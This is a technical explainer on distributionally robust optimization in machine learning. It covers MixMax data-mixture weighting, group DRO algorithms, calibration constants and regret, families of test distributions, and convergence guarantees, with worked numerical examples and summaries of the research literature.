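In the simplest useful example, the model has no inputs and predicts a single probability for label 1. The true probability is 0.9 in domain A and 0.4 in domain B. With weight w on A, the best prediction is 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w). The table gives the cross-entropy on each domain, using natural logarithms.

| Weight on A | Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Entropy of the mixture |
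|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.876 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.493 | 0.802 | 0.647 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 1.424 | 0.325 |

With equal weights, the loss on coin B is 0.802. Reducing A's weight to 0.2 brings the loss on both coins to 0.693, which is an increase of 0.2 for A. The mixture's entropy also peaks at this weight. The model then predicts 0.5, as would a model that had learned nothing about either coin. This mixture minimises the worst-case loss, but a developer might prefer a different objective.

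The losses don't always end up equal. If label 1 had probability 0.6 in B instead of 0.4, no mixture could reach 0.5, and training on B alone would give the highest entropy. B's loss would be 0.673 and A's only 0.551. Thudi and Maddison found a similar pattern in a regression test with three domains. The labels were always 0.1 in one domain, always 0.8 in another, and varied between 0.3 and 0.7 in the third. MixMax balanced the two extreme domains, so the model predicted about 0.45. The middle domain needed no weight because its error was already lower.

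### The MixMax algorithm

MixMax needs a predictor f_i for each domain, and developers can get one by training a separate model on each source. If the domains are of similar size, this takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data. The weights start out equal, and each step then does the following:

1. Combine the predictors into an estimate of the best function for the current mixture, f_w(x) = Σ_i w_i p_i(x) f_i(x) / Σ_i w_i p_i(x), where p_i(x) is the density of input x in domain i.
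2. Measure the combined function's average loss on a sample from each domain, and add up these losses using the weights w_i.
3. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the weights.
4. Multiply each weight by the exponential of a step size times its gradient, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

The loop doesn't train any models. For cross-entropy with exact predictors, the gradient for each weight is that domain's loss, up to a constant that cancels in the rescaling. In the coin example, with a step size of 2, A's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.35, then to 0.28, and approaches 0.2.

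The densities matter when there is covariate shift. If an input is ten times as common in A as in B, then with equal weights the combined prediction should count A's predictor ten times as heavily for that input. If the inputs have the same distribution in every domain, the densities cancel and the combination is a plain weighted average. Otherwise someone has to estimate them, which takes large amounts of data when the inputs have many dimensions. Thudi and Maddison call this the main technical limitation, but note that it doesn't affect models that generate whole sequences of text, because the entire sequence can count as the label, leaving no input.

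Developers can use the final weights to train a new model on the mixture, or keep the combined function f_w as an ensemble. The ensemble avoids another training run, but each prediction takes more compute because it requires all k models.

### How well it works in practice

Thudi and Maddison first tested MixMax on artificial sequences of up to ten tokens, drawn from an alphabet of four. The domains were three Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The training set had 800 sequences of each length from each chain. They used 600 of these to train a very small transformer per chain and the other 200 to find the weights. They compared the resulting weights with equal weights, those from DoReMi and the average weights from a group DRO run.

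Thudi and Maddison scored each set of weights by the worst-case loss of the exact best predictor for that mixture, which separates the quality of the weights from any errors in training. Across 15 sets of random chains, MixMax had the lowest average worst-case loss at every level of similarity between the chains, and its lead was larger when the chains were less alike. It came close to a version that used the true probabilities. The group DRO weights did about as well as equal weights. Group DRO is meant to train a model, so they also compared its model with the MixMax ensemble, which did better. The comparison with DoReMi is less informative because DoReMi's weights are meant to reduce excess loss, and the test measured raw loss.

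The other experiments used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees. XGBoost has no fixed list of parameters for the usual group DRO algorithms to update, so the only baseline was balancing, which gives every group the same total weight. Thudi and Maddison took ten states from ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting income from US census records, and grouped people by race or sex. On CelebA, a dataset of yes-or-no annotations of celebrity photographs, they predicted the "attractive" label and grouped photographs by the "young" or "pale skin" annotation. They also created harder versions of each task by keeping only one or two features for ACSIncome and five or ten for CelebA.

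The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, first for balancing and then for a new model trained with MixMax weights. Each figure averages five random splits of the data.

| Dataset and groups | All features | 2 or 10 features | 1 or 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, race | 80.0 → 80.3 | 70.7 → 70.6 | 53.7 → 53.7 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 81.1 → 81.1 | 71.4 → 71.6 | 56.5 → 58.1 |
| CelebA, young | 75.6 → 76.0 | 62.5 → 64.8 | 53.8 → 57.0 |
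| CelebA, pale skin | 77.3 → 77.1 | 66.8 → 67.1 | 59.5 → 59.4 |

MixMax gained 1.6, 2.3 and 3.2 points in three of the 12 settings. In the other nine, the difference was between −0.2 and 0.4 points. The gain of 1.6 is uncertain because the MixMax result had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the splits. All three gains came in settings where features had been removed. This fits the theory. With fewer features, groups are more likely to have different label rates for the same input, and the weights then determine which group's rate the model follows.

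Thudi and Maddison also trained a separate model for each group to estimate how much improvement was possible. MixMax tended to gain more where these specialists outperformed balancing by more, with a correlation of 0.79. One exception was race with one feature, where the specialists' worst accuracy was 6.3 points higher than balancing's but MixMax gained nothing.

Part of the explanation may be that MixMax optimises cross-entropy rather than accuracy. In that same setting, the worst group's average loss fell from 0.707 with the balanced model to 0.688 with MixMax, although the result varied considerably between splits. For CelebA's young groups with five features, it fell from 0.706 to 0.670. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, as in the coin example, so the balanced model did worse than that on its worst group in both settings. MixMax had the lower worst-group loss in nine of the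 12 settings.

The ensembles performed worse than the retrained models. Their worst-group accuracy was below that of balancing in eight of the 12 settings. With all features and groups defined by sex, it was 76.6%, compared with 81.1% for balancing. One likely reason is that an ensemble uses the estimated densities for every prediction, while retraining uses them only to choose the weights.

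## Which worst case should be minimised?

The DRO solution for the two biased coins has a loss of 0.693 on both, but coin A is easier to predict. A model that knew the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.325 on coin A and 0.673 on coin B. The DRO solution's loss is therefore 0.368 higher than that model's on A and only 0.020 higher on B.

| Aim | Weight on A | Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Excess on A | Excess on B |
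|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case loss | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.020 |
| Lowest average loss, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.493 | 0.802 | 0.168 | 0.129 |
| Lowest worst-case excess loss | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.474 | 0.822 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

Compared with the last row, minimising the worst-case loss lowers the loss on B by 0.129 but raises the loss on A by 0.219. The imbalance grows as B gets noisier. If B consisted of fair coin flips, no model could bring its loss below 0.693, and the mixture would put all its weight on B, leaving no data from A in training.

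Słowik and Bottou illustrate the same problem with a domain of photographs taken by bad cameras. The loss is highest on this domain however the model is trained, so minimising the worst-case loss amounts to optimising for that domain alone. This can reduce the loss there slightly while greatly increasing it on other domains, until their losses are nearly as high. Słowik and Bottou say the ideal remedy is to fix the data collection.

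### Calibration constants

When better data isn't available, a designer can instead minimise the worst-case excess loss, max_P [ R(θ, P) − r_P ], where r_P is the reference loss for domain P. Słowik and Bottou call this *calibrated DRO* and the reference losses *calibration constants*. Raising a domain's constant tends to lower its weight, but adding the same amount to every constant doesn't change the solution. The constants don't affect which model minimises an average loss, because they shift every model's average by the same amount.

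A single mixture can still solve the calibrated problem under the conditions in the previous section, but the hardest mixture is now the one that maximises

min_θ Σ_i w_i R_i(θ) − Σ_i w_i r_i.

If the loss is cross-entropy and each domain's constant is its own entropy, this equals the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its domains. For the two coins, it reaches its maximum of 0.149 when A has a weight of 0.53.

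Subtracting the same constant from every domain's loss gives ordinary DRO. If each constant is the best achievable risk on its domain alone, written r*_P, the excess loss is called *regret*. Taking the constants from one reference model, as DoReMi does, takes less compute than training a specialist for every domain. But if the reference model does badly on a domain, the constant there is high, so the excess loss looks small and the domain may get too little weight.

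*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) also considers using the squared error of a model that always predicts zero as the constant. With squared error, the choice of constant matters for the coins. The prediction is 0.5 with equal constants, 0.65 with the best achievable risks and 0.4 with the always-zero model's error. However, if the labels 0 and 1 were swapped, the always-zero constant would give the original label 1 a probability of 0.9. The always-zero constant therefore makes sense only when zero is a natural default.

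Regret is harder to use in practice because r*_P has to be estimated. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for groups of patients who have had different medical tests. Outcomes are often harder to predict for patients who have had fewer tests, however well the model is trained. For each group, the method repeatedly holds out a different set of patients, chooses and trains a model on the rest, and measures its loss on the held-out patients. It then averages these losses and lowers the result by a margin for uncertainty, because an estimate that is too high would hide room for improvement.

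On a version of a US health survey designed to make some groups harder than others, the method's worst-group excess loss was 0.278, against 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives. The method also shares information between groups, so excess loss may not account for the whole gain. On a small heart-disease dataset whose hospitals used separate sets of features, the method did worse than the alternatives, at 0.219 against 0.178 to 0.201. Konti and colleagues think unreliable constants are a likely reason. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which made the hospital appear to have far more room for improvement.

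### What counts as acceptable

Even a perfect estimate of r*_P doesn't settle what the constants should be. If a group's data is poor, its best achievable risk is high, and regret treats a high loss on that group as acceptable. Słowik and Bottou argue that choosing the constants means deciding which results are acceptable, and that the mathematics can't make this decision. They recommend five steps:

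1. Identify the subpopulations at risk in the available data.
2. Find the best performance the chosen kind of model can reach on each one separately. If a subpopulation has little data, add data from the others and tune how much it counts.
3. Decide whether these results are acceptable. If they aren't, find out why, and improve the data or the model before using DRO.
4. Use DRO, with the results from step 2 as constants, to train one model that is not much worse on any subpopulation.
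5. Deploy the model experimentally and examine its worst errors. If they reveal a subpopulation that the designers missed, add it and start again.

Step 3 comes before DRO because no shared model can do better on a subpopulation than the best model for that subpopulation alone. The shared model may also need to be larger than any of these single-subpopulation models, since it has to handle all the subpopulations.

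### What minimax regret guarantees

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) studies the choice r_P = r*_P in detail. In one example, the task is to estimate the mean under squared error for two distributions. The first always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

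| Estimate | Risk on the constant | Risk on the coin | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO gives 0.6, which lowers the risk on the coin by 0.03 and raises it on the constant by 0.21. Minimising worst-case regret gives 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also prove a guarantee for models trained on finite data. If some model is within 0.1 of the best achievable risk on every distribution in the family, then so is the model with the lowest worst-case regret on the training data, up to a sampling error that shrinks as the data grows. The corresponding guarantee for DRO limits only the highest risk. For example, if two domains have the same mean but variances of 1 and 100, the regret guarantee allows a squared error of about 1 on the first and 100 on the second, while the DRO guarantee allows about 100 on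 both.

Freni and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends to mixtures of the domains. A mixture's best achievable risk can't be lower than the weighted average of its domains' best risks, so a model's regret on the mixture is at most the weighted average of its regrets on the domains. If the inputs have the same distribution in every domain and the model is flexible enough, a limit on regret also covers new domains whose average labels are a blend of those in training, however noisy the new labels are. A limit on squared error may not cover them, because extra noise can push the error above it.

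Minimising regret can also give a poor compromise. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, the best achievable risks on two domains are 0 and 0.4. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9, and another has, say, 0.51 and 0.4. Their worst-case regrets are 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the first model, even though its risk is only 0.01 lower on the first domain and 0.5 higher on the second. DRO selects the other model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

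### Which distributions to include

The designer also has to choose the test family. The table compares five common kinds.

| Test family | Shifts it covers | How pessimistic it is | Group labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named groups | Any change in the groups' proportions | Mild if the groups are few and broad | Needed |
| All subpopulations above a given size | Any subpopulation, named or not | High, since it includes subpopulations defined by the model's errors | Not needed |
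| Divergence ball | Reweightings of the training distribution, up to a limit | Depends on the radius, and a few examples can gain great weight | Not needed |
| Wasserstein ball | Changes in the examples' values, small on average | Depends on the radius and the measure of distance | Not needed |
| Adversarial perturbations | A small change to each example | High, since every example can have its own worst change | Not needed |

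With named groups, the family of distributions contains only mixtures of those groups, with each group's own distribution held fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) enlarges the family by also letting the distribution within each group shift. In the paper's tests, the worst-group accuracy of another method, PDE, fell by about 34.7% when the minority group's own distribution changed.

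A designer without group labels can guard against every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. *DORO* (2021) points out that the only group information this requires is the size of the smallest group. When the losses vary continuously, the worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst α of the examples. This is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), and an equivalent formula is

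min_η { η + (1/α) E[ max(ℓ − η, 0) ] },

in which only losses above the threshold η add to the second term.

CVaR is pessimistic because it allows any selection of examples, including selection by label. Suppose all the data comes from one coin that gives label 1 with probability 0.65, so there are no groups to protect. Minimising CVaR with α = 1/2 still leads to a prediction of 0.5, which gives every example a loss of 0.693. Predicting 0.65 would give a higher average loss, 0.864, on the half of the data with the highest losses, which contains all the 0s and some of the 1s.

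A *divergence ball* contains every distribution Q for which E_P[ f(dQ/dP) ] is at most a radius ρ, where dQ/dP is the factor by which Q reweights each example and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) shows that minimising the worst-case loss over this ball also concentrates on the highest losses, and includes CVaR as a limiting case. With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², a group that makes up a share α of the data has a divergence of ½(1/α − 1), so covering a 10% group takes a radius of 4.5. That ball also contains distributions that give 1% of the examples 31% of the weight, whereas CVaR with α = 0.1 would limit them to 10%.

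Duchi and Namkoong found that this approach often improved performance on difficult subpopulations but moderately lowered average performance. They do not give a general method for choosing f and ρ, but suggest testing candidates on validation sets chosen to differ from one another, for example by label.

For classification, optimising for the worst-case reweighting of individual examples may help less than expected. If a classifier gets a share e of all examples wrong, its error rate on the worst subpopulation of size α is e/α, or 1 if e is larger than α. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a similar result for divergence balls. They also show that if the model can represent any function and data is unlimited, robust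 training with a standard loss such as cross-entropy produces the best classifier for the original training distribution. They propose restricting the shifts considered to those with some structure.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that common divergence balls also exclude any distribution with inputs absent from the training distribution. The Wasserstein distance allows new inputs because it measures how far, on average, examples must move to turn one distribution into another. Wasserstein balls therefore suit measurement errors and slight changes in lighting better than changes in group proportions. Raising the share of night photographs from 10% to 40% would require turning 30% of all the images from day into night, and a ball large enough for that would allow many other changes too.

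The choice between raw loss and regret also matters for these balls. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, let the test distribution lie anywhere within a distance ε of the training distribution. DRO's worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible when there are few outputs to predict, but with p inputs and m outputs it can be worse by a factor that grows at least as fast as √min(p, m). Minimising regret directly avoids this problem.

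Adversarial perturbations are limited for each example, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average change, so some examples can move a long way. In image classification, the aim is usually to cover every change that a person wouldn't notice. Słowik and Bottou point out that a strict limit on pixel changes leaves out some unnoticeable changes, while a loose one includes changes that would affect a person too. Those harder changes can dominate the worst case. Calibration constants could correct for this, but setting them would require training a specialist for each possible perturbation, and there are far too many.

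### Finding the groups

Treating each source as a domain provides group labels without extra annotation, and Chen and colleagues report that this is still the most common practice in language-model pretraining. In other settings, group labels can be expensive. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Group DRO needs them for the validation data as well as the training data.

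Sources may also be too coarse. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DoReMi worked better on a dataset with 22 domains than on one with eight, although the datasets differ in other ways too. Domains can instead be found by clustering. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) converts each document into a vector that represents its meaning, groups the vectors into up to 1,000 clusters, then removes some clusters and merges those that are close together. Topic Over Source also clusters documents, but then uses a language model to name the topics and trains a classifier to label the whole dataset. *Rethinking Data Mixture* describes an earlier comparison in which clustering examples by how their losses changed over several training runs worked better than clustering them by their vectors.

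*ProME* (2026) constructs groups for classification from the inputs and class labels alone. The aim is still high accuracy on the real groups, whose labels are unavailable during training.

Finer groups give a stronger guarantee, since every coarse group is a mixture of the finer ones inside it. But they also make the worst case more pessimistic and leave less data for estimating each group's loss. In the limit, every example is its own group, and the worst-case loss is the highest loss on any one example. The exact division may not matter much, though. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which proposes a reweighting method for tasks with structured outputs, tried five ways of grouping the data and found stable results across nearby levels of detail.

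### Worst case or average?

The best argument for minimising the average loss is that, when the designer knows the test proportions, minimising anything else adds avoidable loss. The average also needs no calibration constants to keep a noisy domain from dominating merely because its loss is high. Duchi and Namkoong caution that a worst-case method isn't guaranteed to beat ordinary training on shifts other than the worst one.

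The argument for minimising the worst-case loss is strongest when those proportions are unknown or likely to change. In Konti and colleagues' medical example, the size of each group depends on which tests doctors ordered, and that can change with clinical practice. The model can also change the proportions. Słowik and Bottou describe how people with minority accents may stop using a voice assistant that understands them poorly, which leaves less data from them for the next version. A good average loss is also little help to people in a group the model serves badly.

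Kuhn and colleagues connect the worst-case aim to *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. For example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown split. Economists have formalised this preference as choosing the option with the best worst-case expected outcome. Evidence that many people reason this way doesn't show that they should.

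A designer who knows the proportions only roughly can use a smaller family. If coin A will supply between 40% and 60% of the test data, the designer need only include the two mixtures at the ends of that range, because every mixture in between is a blend of them. Minimising the worst-case cross-entropy over these two gives a prediction of 0.6, compared with 0.5 when any mixture is possible and 0.65 when the mixture is known to be equal.

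## Do alternating updates of model and weights converge?

The test family here is again the k training domains. MixMax searches over the weights alone, using predictors that are already trained. Group DRO usually alternates between updating the weights for the current model and updating the model for the current weights. When the losses are convex, the worst-case risk of the model averaged over all rounds approaches the lowest possible value. The guarantees are much weaker for neural networks. To minimise excess loss instead, a developer subtracts each domain's calibration constant from its loss when updating the weights.

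### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues based their algorithm on a 2009 method by Nemirovski and colleagues for minimax problems. Starting from some model θ and, usually, equal weights, each round goes as follows:

1. Pick a domain i at random, with equal chances, and draw an example x from it.
2. Measure the loss ℓ(θ, x).
3. Multiply w_i by exp(η_w·ℓ(θ, x)), where η_w is the step size for the weights.
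4. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Replace θ with θ − η_θ·w_i·∇ℓ(θ, x), where η_θ is the step size for the model.

Lines 3 and 4 perform the same kind of exponentiated gradient step as MixMax, using the sampled loss to estimate the gradient, R_i(θ). In practice, Sagawa's team use small batches of examples and add momentum to the model's updates. They report that a run takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

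An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the domain with the highest average loss in each round. Sagawa's team found this algorithm unstable in some settings, and they say gradual updates are important for stability.

### Two domains and one parameter

Suppose the model is a single number θ, and the risks on two domains are

R_1(θ) = (θ − 1)²,
R_2(θ) = (θ + 1)² + 1.

The risks are equal at θ = −0.25, where both are 1.5625. This is the DRO solution, since moving θ either way raises one of them. With weight w on the first domain, the weighted risk is lowest at θ = 2w − 1, so w = 0.375 gives the DRO solution.

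Suppose a developer refits the model fully to the worst domain in each round. At θ = 1 the risks are 0 and 5, so the developer refits to the second domain, which gives θ = −1. There the risks are 4 and 1, so the next refit returns the model to θ = 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Averaging the two values gives θ = 0, where the worst-case risk is 2.

Small steps work better. Suppose both step sizes are 0.2 and each round uses the exact risks of both domains. At θ = 0 with equal weights, the risks are 1 and 2. Multiplying the weights by e^0.2 and e^0.4 and rescaling gives 0.450 and 0.550. The weighted risk now has a gradient of about 0.2, so θ moves to −0.04. The table shows the state at the start of each round.

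| Round | Weight on first domain | θ | First risk | Second risk | Average θ so far | Worst-case risk of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 0.450 | −0.040 | 1.081 | 1.922 | −0.020 | 1.961 |
| 3 | 0.409 | −0.097 | 1.203 | 1.816 | −0.046 | 1.911 |
| 6 | 0.353 | −0.239 | 1.536 | 1.579 | −0.122 | 1.771 |
| 10 | 0.363 | −0.276 | 1.629 | 1.524 | −0.183 | 1.668 |
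| 20 | 0.376 | −0.248 | 1.557 | 1.566 | −0.218 | 1.611 |
| 100 | 0.375 | −0.250 | 1.563 | 1.563 | −0.244 | 1.572 |

The model overshoots slightly, then settles. The average is slower because it includes the early rounds, but there is a simple reason why it must reach the same place. Each round adds 0.2·(R_1 − R_2), which equals −0.2·(4θ + 1), to log(w/(1 − w)). Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

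average θ = −0.25 − log(w/(1 − w)) / (0.8T).

As long as the weights stay away from 0 and 1, the last term shrinks to nothing as T grows.

The logarithm is a running total of past loss differences, and a developer who refits to the current worst domain doesn't keep one. Suppose the developer instead refits to the domain with the largest *total* loss so far, using equal weights when the totals tie. The model then goes through 0, −1, 1 and −1, the totals reach 9 each, and the cycle repeats. The jumps are as large as before, but the model's average value is now exactly −0.25. This rule has no such guarantee in general, but small steps do if the losses are convex and bounded.

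### Why the average converges

The proof treats training as a game between two players, one choosing models and the other choosing weights. A player's *regret* compares its results with those of the best single choice it could have made for every round, knowing in advance what the other player would do. Let θ_t and w_t be the choices in round t, θ̄ and w̄ their averages over T rounds, and A the average weighted risk:

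A = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i w_{t,i} R_i(θ_t).

The two average regrets are

ε_w = max_i (1/T) Σ_t R_i(θ_t) − A,
ε_θ = A − min_θ Σ_i w̄_i R_i(θ).

With V for the lowest possible worst-case risk, the whole argument fits in one chain:

max_i R_i(θ̄) ≤ max_i (1/T) Σ_t R_i(θ_t)
= A + ε_w
= min_θ Σ_i w̄_i R_i(θ) + ε_θ + ε_w
≤ V + ε_θ + ε_w.

The first line holds because the risks are convex, so the averaged model does at least as well on each domain as the models do on average. The next two lines follow from the definitions. The last holds because the lowest risk on a single mixture never exceeds V. The averaged model is therefore within ε_θ + ε_w of optimal. The chain also shows that w̄ is close to a hardest mixture, which partly justifies averaging the weights over a run, as DoReMi does. The earlier problem of mixtures with several minimisers can still arise when training a new model on w̄.

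It remains to show that both regrets shrink. For the weights, suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and give each domain a score of exp(η_w × its total loss so far). The scores are the weights before rescaling, and they add up to k at the start. In a round with weighted average loss a, their sum grows by a factor of at most exp(η_w·a + η_w²/8). By the end, it must be at least as large as the score of the domain with the largest total loss. Taking logarithms gives

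ε_w ≤ (log k)/(η_w T) + η_w/8,

and the best step size makes this √(log k / (2T)). After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.011 with 10 domains and 0.019 with 1,000, so adding domains costs little by this measure.

For the model, suppose gradients have length at most G and the starting point is within a distance D of every allowed model. By convexity, the loss difference between θ_t and any other model is at most the gradient at θ_t times the displacement between them. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) also uses this step. Each gradient step either brings θ closer to the comparison model or the loss difference in that round is small. Summing over the rounds gives ε_θ ≤ DG/√T for the best step size. The total error is therefore of order 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

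### Using samples

The developer usually has only sampled losses, so the choice of sampling method matters. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the set of models is convex and bounded, the risks are convex, losses lie between 0 and 1, gradients are bounded, and the algorithm can freely draw new examples from every domain. The table leaves out constant factors.

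| Method | Examples per round | Error after T rounds | Examples needed for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues: domain picked with equal chances | 1 | k√(log k / T) | k² log k / ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues: every domain sampled | k | √(log k / T) | k log k / ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues: domain picked according to its weight | 1 | √(k log k / T) | k log k / ε² |

The first method is slower because it samples only one domain per round. The analysis multiplies each sampled loss by k to keep the estimates correct on average. With 10 domains, a loss of 0.5 then counts as 5 in one round out of ten and as 0 in the others, and this variation slows convergence. With four domains and every size constant set to 1, the full bounds guarantee an expected error of 0.1 after about 153,000 examples for the first method and 38,000 for the second. In general, any method needs at least on the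 order of k/ε² examples, so the improved rates are within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

In the third method, the model is easy to update because sampling domains in proportion to their weights gives the right expected gradient. The weights are harder to update because each step reveals only the chosen domain's loss, ℓ. This is a *bandit* problem, like that of a gambler who learns the payout of only the slot machine they play. Zhang and colleagues use a bandit algorithm called Exp3-IX, which divides 1 − ℓ by the domain's weight plus a small constant γ, and lowers the weight according to the result. The constant biases the estimate slightly, but prevents enormous estimates when a weight is close to zero.

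Zhang and colleagues also identify gaps in earlier proofs of similar rates. One method drew an example from every domain and reused those examples for k rounds. By the third round, the model already depended on those examples, so its losses on them were no longer unbiased estimates of its risks. Its developers later switched to bandit algorithms too.

### What changes for neural networks

The regret argument uses convexity twice, once to average the models and once to bound the model's regret. Neither step works for a neural network's parameters. Thudi and Maddison describe existing group DRO methods for modern non-linear models as unstable heuristics that need a lot of compute. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses exponential weights to train language models, but proves its regret result only for an idealised case with convex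 losses and a bounded set of models. Training only the last layer of a network can restore convexity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* proves a 1/√T rate for its variant of group DRO when the network's features are fixed, and states that the result doesn't cover training all the parameters.

The algorithm can also fail to reach the DRO solution. In Słowik and Bottou's example with two tanh curves, gradient steps lead away from this solution, and the changing weights then make the model jump from one side of it to the other. Słowik and Bottou conclude that, for practical purposes, such an algorithm is not substantially different from minimising the risk on a well-chosen mixture.

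#### Guarantees for non-convex losses

In recent proofs for non-convex losses, the target is a *near-stationary point* of the worst-case risk, meaning a model close to one where the worst-case risk is nearly flat or where the gradients of the worst domains nearly cancel out. Such a point may be a poor local solution, so these results don't bound the distance from V.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, study gradient descent on the model combined with exponentiated gradient updates to the weights. Their version also lets the distribution within each group shift. They prove that the algorithm reaches a near-stationary point with tolerance ε in on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, so halving the tolerance can take 64 times as many. Each iteration goes through the whole training set. The proof assumes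 that no weight falls below a fixed positive level, which the algorithm doesn't enforce.

*Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves the rate to 1/ε⁵ for a class of problems that includes group DRO, so halving the tolerance takes 32 times as many iterations. Its two methods smooth the sharp corners in the objective, which lets them use momentum, as most neural network training does. For one of the methods, the result applies to a model picked at random from the run, and the proof needs an extra condition to show that this model is close to a stationary point of the original problem.

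*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a step count of order 1/ε⁴ for a related problem that combines several datasets, or 1/ε² if the loss is convex. But each step requires finding the exact worst example for every dataset, which is a non-convex problem in general, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the total computation.

#### The last model and the average model

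Even with convex losses, the last model in a run can fail to converge when the average does. In the example with two quadratic risks, θ settled because both curves bend upwards, which straight-line losses don't do. In the earlier example of two domains with conflicting labels and absolute error, the losses are θ and 1 − θ, and the DRO solution is θ = 1/2. With step sizes of 0.2, exact losses and equal starting weights, a θ that starts at 0.6 swings between about 0.4 and 0.6 every 31 rounds. Its average approaches 1/2, but θ itself never settles. If the model's update uses the old weights instead of the new ones, the swings initially grow by about 2% per round.

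*Optimistic* updates reduce this circling by anticipating the next gradient, usually adding the latest change in the gradient to its current value. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) proves that the last pair of choices converges to a solution for smooth convex-concave games, given a small enough constant step size. But both players must choose probabilities that sum to 1, so the result applies to choosing how to combine a fixed list of models, but not to training a network's parameters. The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that the last choices can converge arbitrarily slowly, although the averages converge at a rate of 1/T.

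Practice also differs from the theory in the choice of model. In their main comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues kept the model from the training epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, but their convergence theorem is about the average of all the models.

#### Small domains and step sizes

Small domains make the weights noisy. The smallest group in one of Sagawa's datasets has 56 of the 4,795 training examples. Batches of 128 drawn from the pooled data would contain an average of 1.5 examples from this group, and about one batch in five would contain none. Sampling every group equally avoids this, but repeats the same 56 examples many times. Konti and Shen's team warn that group DRO may give too much weight to small, noisy groups. It can also give them too little. If a network memorises a small group, the group's training loss falls and so does its weight, even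 if the network still does badly on new examples from that group. Sagawa's team counter this by adding C/√n_i to the loss of a group with n_i examples, where C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for 56 examples and 0.027 for 5,600.

The step size for the weights determines how quickly they respond to differences in loss. If one domain's loss is consistently 0.5 higher than another's, the ratio of their weights doubles in about 139 rounds with a step size of 0.01, but in less than two rounds with a step size of 1. If the step size is too small, the weights may hardly change before training ends, while a large one makes them react to noise. In the quadratic example, when the model refits fully to the current weights in each round, the weights converge only for step sizes below about 1.07.

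The theoretical step sizes depend on the length of the run and on bounds for the gradients and the set of models, and these bounds are rarely known for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues avoid having to know the run's length by making both step sizes proportional to 1/√t at step t. For their method that samples every domain, this multiplies the error bound by a factor of order log t.

### Training a new model in each round

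Another approach is to assume that ordinary training works well on any fixed mixture. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, call such a training procedure an *oracle*. For any weights, it returns a model whose weighted risk is at most α times the lowest possible, so α = 1.1 allows a 10% excess. In each round, the algorithm sets the weights from the total losses so far and runs the oracle to get a new model.

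After T rounds, a model picked at random from the T models has an expected risk on every domain of at most

αV + √(2 log k / T),

if losses lie between 0 and 1. The proof follows the same chain as before, with the oracle's guarantee in place of the model's regret. It doesn't need the first line, which averages the models, so the risks can be non-convex. With four domains, the second term is 0.24 after 50 rounds, and getting it down to 0.05 takes about 1,100 trained models. Whether α is close to 1 for a neural network is an assumption, because nobody can usually compute the lowest possible risk.

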